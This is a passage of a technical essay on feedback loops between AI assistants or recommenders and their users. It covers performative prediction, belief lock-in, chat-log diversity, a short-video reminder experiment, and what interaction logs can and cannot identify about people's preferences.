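- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.
- The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model.
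- The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1. Exactly one model is then stable, and retraining approaches it from any starting model. In the news example, each round cuts the distance between two models to a fifth. An assistant that starts by predicting 100% goes to 80%, 76% and 75.2%, while one that starts at 50% goes to 70%, 74% and 74.8%.

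For a model that predicts a single number and minimises squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ equals 1, so the condition requires that a one-point change in the prediction changes the person's behaviour by less than one point. The odds rule with $r=2$ fails this condition, because near 50% a one-point change in one round becomes a two-point change in the next.

For each of the theorem's assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining fails to converge without it. But a failure to converge is not always path dependence. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The same could happen if drivers all avoided whichever road an app predicted would be jammed. This is not path dependence because the long-run pattern is the same wherever the model starts.

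A process can break the condition and still reach the same long-run result from different starts. The odds rule with $r=0.5$ breaks it near 0% and 100%, where a tiny change in the share has a large effect on the next round, but every start between those extremes leads to the same long-run share. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, so an engineer who finds that it does not hold has not shown that the user model depends on its early data.

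A second theorem limits the distance between stable and optimal models to $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. If people respond weakly to the model (small $\varepsilon$), the stable model is therefore nearly optimal. This is reassuring about prediction error, but the bound does not measure how far the assistant has moved the person from their unaided behaviour.

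The distance between parameters is also an awkward way to compare neural networks, since two networks with different weights can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead treats the data as depending on the model's predictions. This fits user models better, because people react to what an assistant shows them, not to its parameters.

### People who respond gradually

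The original theory assumes that nothing outside the model retains the effects of earlier interactions, so using the same model at two different times must produce the same data, whatever other models were used in between. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the environment as always reacting as if the current model were the first. This assumption rules out lasting changes in taste like those in drift models of individual users.

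Later versions add memory by letting the next distribution depend on the present one as well as on the model. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, write this as

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1},\theta_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the distribution at time $t$ and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is an unknown rule for how people change.

Suppose the person in the news example moves only a tenth of the way each month towards the frequency that the current model would eventually produce. The stable model still predicts 75%, but with monthly retraining the gap to that value shrinks by 8% a month, compared with 80% if the person responded immediately. An early error therefore takes more than eight months to halve. A two-month trial of a fixed model would show only 19% of its eventual effect.

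Gradual response delays forgetting in this example but does not prevent it, because the person's own tendency still pulls them back. Without that tendency, the person would drift towards the assistant's predictions, which would in turn follow the person's behaviour. Any frequency could then persist, as with $r=1$.

### Data from outside the loop

In practice, some of the data usually come from sources that the assistant does not influence. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data as a mixture:

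$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta)=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta)+\alpha_t P_t.$$

Here $P_t$ is an exogenous distribution, which may change over time, and $\alpha_t$ is its share of the data. The exogenous share weakens the feedback, so the condition for convergence relaxes to

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\beta},$$

where $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest exogenous share in any round. If the original factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 1.2, for example, an exogenous share of 25% brings it down to 0.9.

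In the odds example with $r=2$ and a person with no preference, suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the data comes from unprompted searches that split evenly between the topics. If $\alpha$ is 30%, A's share settles at 82% or 18%, depending on where it starts. The outside data make the result less extreme but do not remove the path dependence. Once $\alpha$ exceeds one half, the share settles at 50% wherever it starts. The theorem gives the same threshold, since the sensitivity of this rule is 2.

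If outside data keep changing, the stable model changes too. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure *regret*, the total extra loss compared with using each round's stable model. They prove that the regret of repeated retraining is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining on recent data works well if the outside world changes slowly, but it can perform badly if the world changes unpredictably.

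In simulations based on credit records of 30,000 people, some simulated applicants adjusted their financial details to improve their predicted score, while an outside group did not react to the model. Increasing the outside group's share reduced regret when that group stayed the same, but increased regret when its characteristics changed at random in every round.

An assistant can have low regret without having recovered the person's unaided behaviour. In the news example, if half of the data came from mornings without the assistant, the stable prediction would be about 72%. This is closer to the unaided rate of 70% than the original prediction of 75% was, but it is still too high.

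### From a pilot group to everyone

An assistant often learns from a small pilot group before its operator releases it to everyone, and the two groups may react differently to its predictions. Suppose that, before the release, 70% of people want short answers, but the assistant predicts 80%. The pilot users go along with the prediction, and 80% of them end up asking for short answers. Other people dislike the assumption, and only 60% of them ask for short answers after the release. The prediction was accurate in the pilot but is 20 points too high for everyone else.

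In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues consider, people in the sample act in ways that make the predictions true, while people in the population act in ways that make them false. They prove limits on how much larger the error can be in the population than in the sample. These limits depend partly on the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour because of the predictions. A larger share makes the limits looser, so an assistant that changes people more can learn less reliably from them.

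German employment records from 1975 to 2017 illustrate the trade-off between using predictions to influence people and limiting the error in those predictions. Job centres can use a predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who receives training, and the training then changes that risk. As the centres assign more people to training, the guaranteed limit on the error becomes looser. Changing people's risk is the purpose of the programme, so reducing that influence to get cleaner data would undermine it. The limit also describes the worst case, and a particular population may react in the same way as the sample.

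### Beliefs that people and AI count twice

Feedback can also act through people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models a group of $N$ agents, one language model and $N-1$ people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every agent makes a new observation with random error. Each keeps a private estimate, which is the average of its own observations, and an aggregate belief, which also includes what others report. People receive reports only from the AI, which receives reports from everyone.

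Each belief carries a weight that reflects how much evidence seems to support it. The AI multiplies the weight of every person's belief by $\lambda_1$, and people multiply the weight of the AI's belief by $\lambda_2$. A value of 1 means the one applying it trusts the other's evidence as much as their own.

The person and the AI each wrongly treat the other's belief as independent evidence. If the person tells the AI about one observation, the AI's answer will partly repeat it. The person then counts the answer as a second piece of evidence, becomes more confident and reports the stronger belief to the AI.

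One unit of weight from a person reaches the AI as $\lambda_1$ units. The AI passes on $\lambda_2$ times that amount to each of the $N-1$ people, so a round trip multiplies the total by

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If this product is at most 1, the aggregate beliefs converge on the truth. When it is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new observations dominate. If it is above 1, the weight of the repeated evidence grows exponentially, new observations arrive too slowly to offset it, and the aggregate beliefs settle on a value that is false with probability 1.

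The theorem must be about the aggregate belief, as its proof is, although the printed statement uses the symbol for the private estimate. The printed version cannot be right because a private estimate is an average of one agent's own observations and always approaches the truth. In 15 simulated runs at each value of the product, aggregate beliefs approached the truth at 0.9 and settled on false values at 1.1. At exactly 1, they moved towards the truth but became overconfident.

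For one person and one AI, the product is $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, so lock-in requires at least one of them to trust the other's evidence more than its own. For an AI and 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both trust values are above 0.1. The researchers add that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so large groups do not automatically meet the condition for lock-in.

The theorem establishes that the final belief is wrong but doesn't give the size of the error. The model's equations imply that the lasting weight of an observation falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2}$ for every round that passes before it arrives. When the product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is 1.1, observations made ten rounds after the start count about 62% as much as the first ones, and the final belief is about as accurate as a plain average over 42 rounds, however long the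 process runs. Just above the threshold, the final error may therefore be small, and the more serious fault is that confidence keeps growing without new evidence to justify it. With full trust and 100 people, the product is 100, and the first one or two rounds almost entirely determine the final belief.

The argument also holds only if nobody corrects for the repetition. The researchers mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data could work against lock-in. An AI that tracked which evidence it had already received from a person could avoid counting it again.

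In a second simulation, 100 agents run by GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on four debates from Reddit. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model that could read the group's opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions became much less varied and gathered near one end of the scale. However, the authority was instructed to pick one of the existing opinions, and the agents were instructed to take an unambiguous stance. Both instructions encourage agreement on a strong view, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would behave the same way.

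### Looking for the loop in chat logs

The same paper looked for signs of this feedback in WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over one year. The researchers extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general topics near the top and specific ones at the bottom. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts belong to distant branches. After removing messages that looked automated, they focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

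If the loop narrows people's ideas, the diversity of users' messages should fall over time. For these value-related concepts, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all concepts, it fell with both models.

The researchers then looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since OpenAI might have trained that version on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Other measures broadly agreed for two of the switches but were ambiguous for the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo.

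A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for the individual user, date, language and other factors. Diversity was lower after more version switches on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance ($p=0.07$).

The researchers call this early-stage evidence and acknowledge that other changes over time could have affected the results and that they don't know why diversity dropped. OpenAI may also not have trained on these particular conversations, so the argument depends on their being similar to ChatGPT use in general. A new version also answers differently, as well as having newer training data. Users might therefore change what they ask because the model has become better at certain tasks, even if it has learned nothing from their earlier beliefs. A narrower range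 of topics in messages is also not the same as a narrower range of opinions, let alone convergence on false ones.

### A campaign whose effects outlasted it

An experiment can give stronger evidence because it assigns the early interaction at random. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. To discourage late-night viewing, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to sleep.

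The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and kept the rest as a control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos for users in the campaign group. The bonus made a reminder more likely but did not guarantee one, and the platform switched it off for each user after the first reminder. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group who were active on the first day.

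In the campaign group, 18.5% of people received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect, as the table shows. The first column of figures compares everyone in the two groups. The second estimates the effect on people who saw a reminder only because of the campaign, and the last two compare everyone again after the campaign ended.

| Outcome | Campaign week, whole group | Campaign week, people who saw a reminder because of it | Week 1 after, whole group | Week 8 after, whole group |
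|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the app | +2.18% | +13.51% | +0.86% | no clear effect |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% | +6.93% | +3.60% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% | +1.19% | no clear effect |
| Time watching live streams | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The increase in night-time use remained statistically significant in all eight weeks after the campaign. The effect on total time was much weaker, at 0.8% to 1.0% for six weeks, and then became indistinguishable from zero. These effects are large given that the average user receives about 400 videos a day and the bonus placed at most one extra reminder in each person's feed during the whole campaign.

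As a check, Luo and colleagues looked at people who could not receive the bonus because they never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. Assignment to the campaign made no difference to their use. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, there was weak evidence of a slight reduction in night-time use. The reminders may have worked as intended for a few of them.

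### Did the recommender learn from the campaign?

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to what the recommender learned. They suggest it had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected too little evidence to correct the mistake. The reminders prompted new responses, which the recommender used to change its later choices.

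Their formal model adds an *inaction zone*, a range within which the platform does not change its policy because updating has a cost. Suppose the recommender estimates a person's preference for celebrity content at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the true value is 0.6. It changes its policy only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. Ordinary data might move the estimate to 0.24, which would leave the policy unchanged. More informative data from a campaign might move it to 0.4, and the recommender would then show more celebrity content even after the campaign ended. In this model, the original mistake is a case of lock-in because ordinary interaction cannot correct it, although an unusual event can.

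The feeds changed in a lasting way. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos among recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share of anime videos was 2.5% higher. The shares of book and car videos were 2.4% and 1.8% lower. Across 38 categories, those that had appeared more often alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain more ($p<0.001$).

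However, celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in those weeks, which would raise its share of recommendations from 2.03% to about 2.04%. Even if the whole change came from the people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, their relative increase would be only about 3.6%. The much larger gain for games is surprising if the recommender had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities. The category analysis also treats each user's days as separate observations. One person's days resemble one another, so the reported significance is probably too strong.

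Luo and colleagues considered whether the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content. In most categories, people watched a larger share of the videos recommended to them. Advertising should have raised this share most in categories related to celebrity content, but the increases had no clear relationship to it ($p=0.23$). They also argue that stronger attachment to the platform would have increased live-stream viewing, which did not change. They do not rule out advertising entirely, but think the recommender also became better at choosing videos within each category.

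Their model predicts that the recommender learns most about users when it has some evidence of their interest but is still uncertain. They divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content they had received before the campaign. During the campaign week, celebrity content's share of recommendations rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second- and third-highest groups, by 0.6% in the two lowest, and not at all in the highest. The pattern fits the prediction, but none of the differences from the highest group was statistically significant.

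A change in habits could explain some of the same results. If the reminders kept people watching later one week, some may have continued to stay up late. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so it might have shown them more of what suits late-night viewers, even without learning anything new about their tastes. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main explanation because they expect it to repeat old viewing patterns, but a new habit of watching at night could change those patterns.

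Interference between the groups is a smaller problem for the main result. The recommender learns from all users together, so some of what it learned from the campaign group may also have affected the control group. This would make the groups more alike, so the measured effect would understate the true one.

The experiment shows that a brief, random change in what people saw affected their behaviour for at least eight weeks. It does not show that the new pattern was permanent. The effect on night-time use roughly halved between the first and eighth weeks after the campaign, which looks more like gradual fading than lock-in. There is suggestive evidence that the recommender's learning caused the persistence, but the platform randomised only the campaign, not the learning. To separate the recommender's learning from people's habits, the platform could have excluded the campaign data from the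 recommender's training for a random half of the campaign group.

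## What interaction logs can and cannot identify

Data *identify* a quantity if an unlimited amount of data would determine its value. Collecting more data reduces random error but cannot distinguish between two explanations that give every possible log the same probability. To find out whether a log can separate what a person wanted from what the assistant caused, one can therefore look for such pairs of explanations. The Pólya urn belongs to one such pair.

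### Two explanations for one record

In the urn model, the assistant offers short and long answers in proportion to how often the person has accepted each, and a person with no preference accepts everything. Suppose the log records only the style of each accepted answer. A rival explanation is that the assistant has no influence at all. Each person picks the style of every answer and has a fixed probability $p$ of picking "short", with the values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1 across people. The probability of a particular sequence of $n$ answers, $k$ of them short, is then

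$$\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp=\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!},$$

which is exactly the urn's formula. For example, the probability of two short answers in a row is $1/2\times 2/3=1/3$ in the urn, and the average of $p^2$ across people is also 1/3. In the urn, a second short answer is more likely after the first because the first added a ball. With fixed tastes, it is more likely because the first answer suggests that this person likes short ones. The two explanations agree for every sequence of every length, so even endless records from endless people could not separate them.

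The match follows from a general result about *exchangeable* sequences, those whose probability does not change when they are reordered. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the Pólya urn as an example of data that are exchangeable but not independent. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that any infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one produced by drawing a hidden parameter once and then sampling independently from the distribution it defines. Any reinforcement process with exchangeable records therefore gives the same distribution of records as a process in which nothing is reinforced and people simply differ.

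Forcing the first answer distinguishes the urn model from fixed tastes. Suppose the assistant gives everyone a short answer first, regardless of the draw, and records it as usual. In the urn model, the urn now holds two short balls and one long, so the next answer is short with probability 2/3. If tastes are fixed, the forced answer carries no information about the person's taste, and the probability stays at 1/2. Among 100 people, about 67 second answers should be short under the urn model and about 50 under fixed tastes.

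This test takes far fewer forced answers at the start than later. After 98 ordinary answers, an evenly divided urn holds 50 balls of each kind. One forced short answer then raises the chance that the next answer is short from 50% to only 50.5%, and raising it to 75% takes 100 forced short answers in a row.

Even a successful test does not show whether the reinforcement comes from the person or the assistant. People may become more likely to choose a style they have already used, or the assistant may offer more of what they accepted, and both would produce the same data. Leaving the forced answers out of the assistant's records for half of the people would help, because any lasting effect in that half would have to come from a change in the person.

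When a log contains no interventions, predicting their effects requires an assumption. Guo and colleagues define an intervention on exchangeable data as leaving the hidden parameters unchanged, so forcing the first choice would keep the chance of a second short answer at one half. That is correct for fixed tastes but wrong for an assistant that adds a ball after a forced answer, and the original log fits both equally well.

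### State dependence and heterogeneity

Economists have the same problem with employment records. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two reasons. Under *true state dependence*, the experience changes a person's preferences or opportunities, so an otherwise identical person who had not been unemployed would behave differently later. Under *heterogeneity*, people already differed in unmeasured ways, and their past predicts their future only because it reveals those differences. A temporary jobs programme can have lasting benefits if unemployment itself causes later unemployment, but its benefits end with the programme if people merely differ.

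For a music service, the corresponding question is why someone who has accepted a jazz track is likely to accept another. Suppose half of the users always have an 80% chance of accepting a jazz track and the other half have a 20% chance. Among users who accepted the last jazz track, 68% will accept the next, compared with 32% of those who rejected it. An analyst who pooled all the users might conclude that accepting one track doubles the chance of accepting the next, even though each user's chance stays the same.

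Comparing each person only with their own past removes this error, but it works badly on short records. Heckman notes that with two observations per person, a standard regression of this kind can never give a positive estimate of the effect of experience, even if the true effect is positive.

Heckman also describes the urn equivalence in a note and explains when it fails. The equivalence requires the urn to gain the same number of balls after either draw. Suppose the assistant adds a short ball after a short answer but nothing after a long one. Starting from one ball of each kind, "short, then long" has probability $1/2\times1/3=1/6$, while "long, then short" has probability $1/2\times1/2=1/4$. With fixed tastes these two orders are always equally likely, so enough records would rule out fixed tastes. Few real policies reinforce every option equally, so the exact equivalence is a special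 case, but distinguishing a policy that comes close to it from fixed tastes would take a great deal of data.

A difference in how often the two orders occur still does not prove that the assistant caused anything. A general shift towards short answers, perhaps because more people had started reading on their phones, would also make "long, then short" the more common order. Heckman describes this case as an urn whose contents change over time regardless of what anyone draws, and acknowledges that his simplest test assumes no such change.

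His own study used seven years of records on married American women. Among women past their childbearing years, having worked before made current employment more likely even after he allowed for unmeasured differences, while the effect for younger women was weak. Methods that allowed for those differences overstated the effect of past work by a large margin. His result also depended on assuming that the unmeasured influences followed a normal distribution. He notes that the data would not have identified the model if the distribution had been arbitrary and able to change over time.

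### Choices that reveal preferences

Choosing something can appear to change a person's taste when it only reveals that taste. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run "free-choice" experiments in which people rank some items, choose between two of them and then rank them all again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, and researchers took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

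Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argue that the same pattern should appear even if preferences never change. Rankings are imperfect measurements, and a choice is another measurement of the same preference. If someone ranks one picture 7th and another 9th but then chooses the one ranked 9th, the original ranking probably understated how much they liked it. A new ranking will tend to correct that error, and the experimenter will count the correction as an effect of choosing.

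Suppose someone rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally but slightly prefers some to others, with all six possible rankings equally likely. If they choose the apple over the banana, three rankings remain, listed here from most to least preferred: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; and cherry, apple, banana. The banana ranks above the cherry in only one of these, so the person should choose it over the cherry about a third of the time. In an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds in this position chose the previously rejected option 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had made no first choice. The researchers compared the 37% with 50% and inferred that preferences had changed, but 37% is close to the result expected if preferences stayed the same.

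Chen and Risen then asked 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. Between the two rankings, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one in the first group. It gained 1.75 places in the second group, even though its members had not yet chosen. In another experiment, 100 people knew that they would receive the print they chose. The gain was 1.94 places when they chose before the second ranking and 0.94 when they chose afterwards. Choosing therefore could not have caused about half of the apparent effect in that experiment. It might have caused the rest, though the difference between the groups fell just short of significance ($p=0.06$).

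Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem behind this argument is wrong as stated, although it holds in a particular case. They also point out that people come to favor the items they chose even in "blind" experiments, where they choose without knowing which item is which, so the choice cannot reveal a preference. The art-print results do not depend on the theorem, but the blind experiments are good evidence that choosing can itself change preferences. Johansson and colleagues (2013) reach the same conclusion from a study of choice blindness, in which researchers mislead people about which option they picked. Like a forced first answer in the urn, both designs keep a person's existing taste from determining what they believe they chose.

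An ordinary interaction log does not show whether an action changed a person's preferences or reflected preferences they already had. If someone skips a song and later gives it a low rating, skipping it may have made them like it less, or they may never have liked it.

### Users who misperceive results

Biechy and colleagues examine a different ambiguity, between the world a user faces and how the user perceives it. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed chance of success. The user may misperceive the result of a choice, but learns from the perceived result as if it were correct. An AI observer sees only the sequence of choices, not the real or perceived results.

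Let $u$ be the probability that the user perceives a success as a success, and $v$ the probability that they perceive a failure as a success. An option with a true success rate of $\mu$ then appears to have the rate

$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose a chatbot's suggestions for fixing a computer work 40% of the time. A user recognises every success but also counts half of the failures as successes, perhaps because the problem seems to go away for a while. The apparent success rate is $0.4+0.5\times0.6=0.7$, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose suggestions work 70% of the time.

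In the proof, the two users start with the same beliefs and both choose by Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each option from the user's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Their first choices therefore have the same distribution. Each option produces a perceived success with the same probability for both users, so their updated beliefs also have the same distribution, as do their next choices, and so on for any number of rounds. The argument would work for any other rule that uses only what the user has perceived.

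Therefore, no method can use the choices of these two users to tell them apart. Its chance of calling the unbiased user biased and its chance of calling the biased user unbiased add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. When Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated histories of each type, with up to 800 choices per history, accuracy stayed at 50%.

This non-identifiability matters less if the observer only wants to know which option is best. The bias multiplies the difference between any two success rates by $u-v$. In the example, options with true rates of 0.4 and 0.6 appear to have rates of 0.7 and 0.8, so the user still learns to prefer the better one, but more slowly. The order reverses only for someone who is more likely to see a failure as a success than to recognize a real success. An observer can also avoid the problem by checking the results, for example by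 testing whether the computer works. In the simulations, an observer who saw the outcomes learned to separate the two types.

### The confirmation trap

Confirmation bias can harm the user more, because it grows with confidence. In the version Biechy and colleagues study, a person recognises every success but becomes less likely to notice an option's failures as they come to trust it.

Suppose a person's initial beliefs about an option are equivalent to having seen one success and one failure, so their confidence in it is 1/2. Let their chance of noticing a failure be $(1-\text{confidence})^2$. They notice the first failure with probability 1/4. If they mistake it for a success, their confidence rises to 2/3, and they notice the next failure with probability 1/9, then 1/16, and so on. If they keep using an option that always fails, the probability that they never notice is

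$$\frac34\times\frac89\times\frac{15}{16}\times\dots=\frac12.$$

Without the square, these chances would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the person would be certain to notice eventually. In the squared version, confidence suppresses failures faster than new ones arrive to correct it.

The person might still leave the option by trying something else, but Biechy and colleagues prove that a user with this bias has a positive probability of never doing so if their initial beliefs give vanishingly little weight to an alternative being nearly perfect. They call this a *confirmation trap*. It is a form of lock-in because the person's own experience no longer corrects their belief.

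In one simulation, 4,000 biased users chose among options that succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, 1,824 of them were trapped on the 50% option, and their average loss across all 4,000, compared with always choosing the best option, was 17 times that of unbiased users. However, all of the users had started out expecting the 50% option to succeed two times in three and each alternative one time in four. People with more open minds would probably be trapped less often.

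Whether choices alone could identify this kind of bias is an open question. The equivalence proof covers only a *static* bias, one whose $u$ and $v$ don't depend on what the user believes.

### Making an option fail

The observer can test for confirmation bias by deliberately making the option fail. An unbiased user notices the failures and switches, while a user with a strong confirmation bias mistakes most of them for successes and keeps choosing the option. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures can distinguish the two users to a chosen accuracy if the user is confident enough in the option beforehand.

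In the main simulation, both types of user start with a confidence of 5/6. The stricter version of the test assigns the option to the user and makes it fail every time. After 16 rounds, the unbiased user's confidence has fallen to 23%, while a biased user who has misread every failure is now 95% confident. The user's next choice then identifies their type with 95% accuracy. In a gentler version, the user chooses freely, and the option fails only when they pick it. This takes 27 rounds, but an unbiased user has an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1. The proof guarantees the result only after 260 rounds.

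These figures describe a bias so extreme that, at the start of the test, the simulated user would notice only about one failure in 3,600. When the researchers weakened the bias until the user initially noticed about one in nine, the stricter test reached the target after about 24 rounds, but the gentler one did not reach it within 600. A user who notices a few failures loses confidence, which weakens the bias, so the user begins to behave like an unbiased one.

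The test can also fail completely when the bias is static. Suppose a user never mistakes a failure for a success but overlooks some successes, so $v=0$. This user sees a forced failure just as the matching unbiased user does, so their choices remain indistinguishable. Forcing a success should separate them, since only the biased user could miss it, but Biechy and colleagues analyse only forced failures. Forced failures do distinguish a user who sees half of all failures as successes from the matching unbiased user. The number of forced failures needed is unknown, and the researchers leave open which interventions would work best for such users.

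Another experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the observer. Given a record of the choices and forced failures, its confidence scores ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time under the stricter test. Its yes-or-no judgements were much worse, levelling off at 68% accuracy, because its threshold for calling a user biased was poorly set.

Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes studies with consenting participants and counter-evidence that people can verify. A person who sticks with a failing option may be right to do so, for example because they know it usually works and assume the service is temporarily down.

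The test can also harm users it finds unbiased. In the simulation, the unbiased user ends with 23% confidence in an option that may be the best one available. Unless someone corrects this belief, the user may avoid the option for a long time, so the test itself can create path dependence.

Data from many users might reduce the need for such tests. If everyone faces the same success rates, the observer may be able to infer those rates from users' combined choices and test only the few people whose behaviour remains ambiguous. But if the rates can vary between users without restriction, a population of biased users can make the same choices as an unbiased population that faces different rates.

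### People who are still learning what they like

Someone with accurate perception can still choose badly at first because they have not yet learned what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer by watching such a person without intervening. The person finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

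The first model assumes that the person is a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by assuming that the person's last choice is the one they like most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, someone who always copied the person's last choice would lose at most 1 more in total than that person.

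The observer cannot recover how much the person likes the options they don't choose. Suppose someone always chooses jazz from jazz, folk and blues. They may value all three at 1/3, or value jazz at 1 and the others at 0. Jazz is a best choice in both cases, so the person is a no-regret learner in both and the log is identical. Any estimate of the person's values will therefore be wrong by at least a fixed amount in at least one of the cases, however long the log becomes. The log also gives an assistant no information about what to play when jazz is unavailable.

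Their second model permits more because the person never stops making mistakes. A *Boltzmann* learner chooses option $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t(a)$ is their current estimate of its value and $\beta$ measures how strongly value affects their choices. They choose better options more often, but worse ones still get some choices. If their estimates converge on the true values, the long-run share $p(a)$ of choices reveals the difference in value between any two options:

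$$R(a)-R(b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

Someone whose choices settle at 60% jazz, 30% folk and 10% blues values jazz above folk by $0.69/\beta$ and folk above blues by $1.10/\beta$. If the person learns quickly enough, the observer's average error goes to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for simple repeated choices and, with suitable weighting, for situations that change as the person acts. They only conjecture a guarantee for a different measure of error, which compares the predicted and true probabilities of every choice.

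The observer must know $\beta$, because doubling it halves every inferred difference. The person must also have tried every option at least once, and the guarantee is weak for options they rarely choose. More fundamentally, these models assume that the observer doesn't influence the choices. If an assistant did influence them, the same formula could give a precise but meaningless answer. For example, if 80% of the answers in an urn record were short, the formula would give a preference for short answers of $1.39/\beta$, even though the person has no preference.

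The confirmation trap also falls outside the no-regret guarantee, because a trapped user loses the same amount on average in every round. An observer who copies that user's last choice will copy the mistake. But the user who sees half of all failures as successes eventually settles on the best option, so the copying rule would find it.

### Recovering true ratings from one snapshot

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, make a much stronger claim. They say that a single table of users' ratings, with no record of when people gave them or what the system recommended, can be enough to recover the ratings that users would have given without the recommender. They also state that this is impossible without strong assumptions about the recommender, since any given rating might reflect either true taste or a recommendation. Their method makes five:

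1. The observed ratings are the true ratings plus a contribution from the recommender, which it calculates from the observed ratings and the similarity between items.
2. A probability can stand in for the unknown record of which recommendations each user followed.
3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. A single number $\alpha$ describes the strength of the feedback, and each further round of recommendations has a correspondingly smaller effect.
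5. The total effect stays small enough for the sum over all rounds to converge.

Under these assumptions, the calculation is short. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the ratings table into separate patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like several horror films, and gives each pattern a strength. Feedback leaves the patterns themselves unchanged but turns a true strength $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ into

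$$\sigma_{\text{obs}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{1-\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}.$$

Solving this equation for each pattern gives the true ratings, up to an overall scale and relative to each user's average.

However, the snapshot does not include the value of $\alpha$. A pattern with an observed strength of 2 has a true strength of 1.53 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, 1 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and 0.78 if $\alpha$ is 1. Sinha and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for all the real datasets because this produced the clearest contrast between observed and recovered ratings. That is reasonable for flagging suspicious ratings, but it isn't an estimate of how strong the feedback was.

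The method also attributes part of every pattern to feedback, and a larger part of the stronger ones. If people strongly agree or disagree about horror films for reasons unrelated to the recommender, the method will still shrink that pattern. It cannot remove a pattern the recommender created from nothing, or restore one the recommender eliminated. Even a full ordered log is not enough to distinguish the urn from fixed tastes, so a snapshot of the same records is not enough either. The method's five assumptions fix the answer in advance by specifying how the recommender works.

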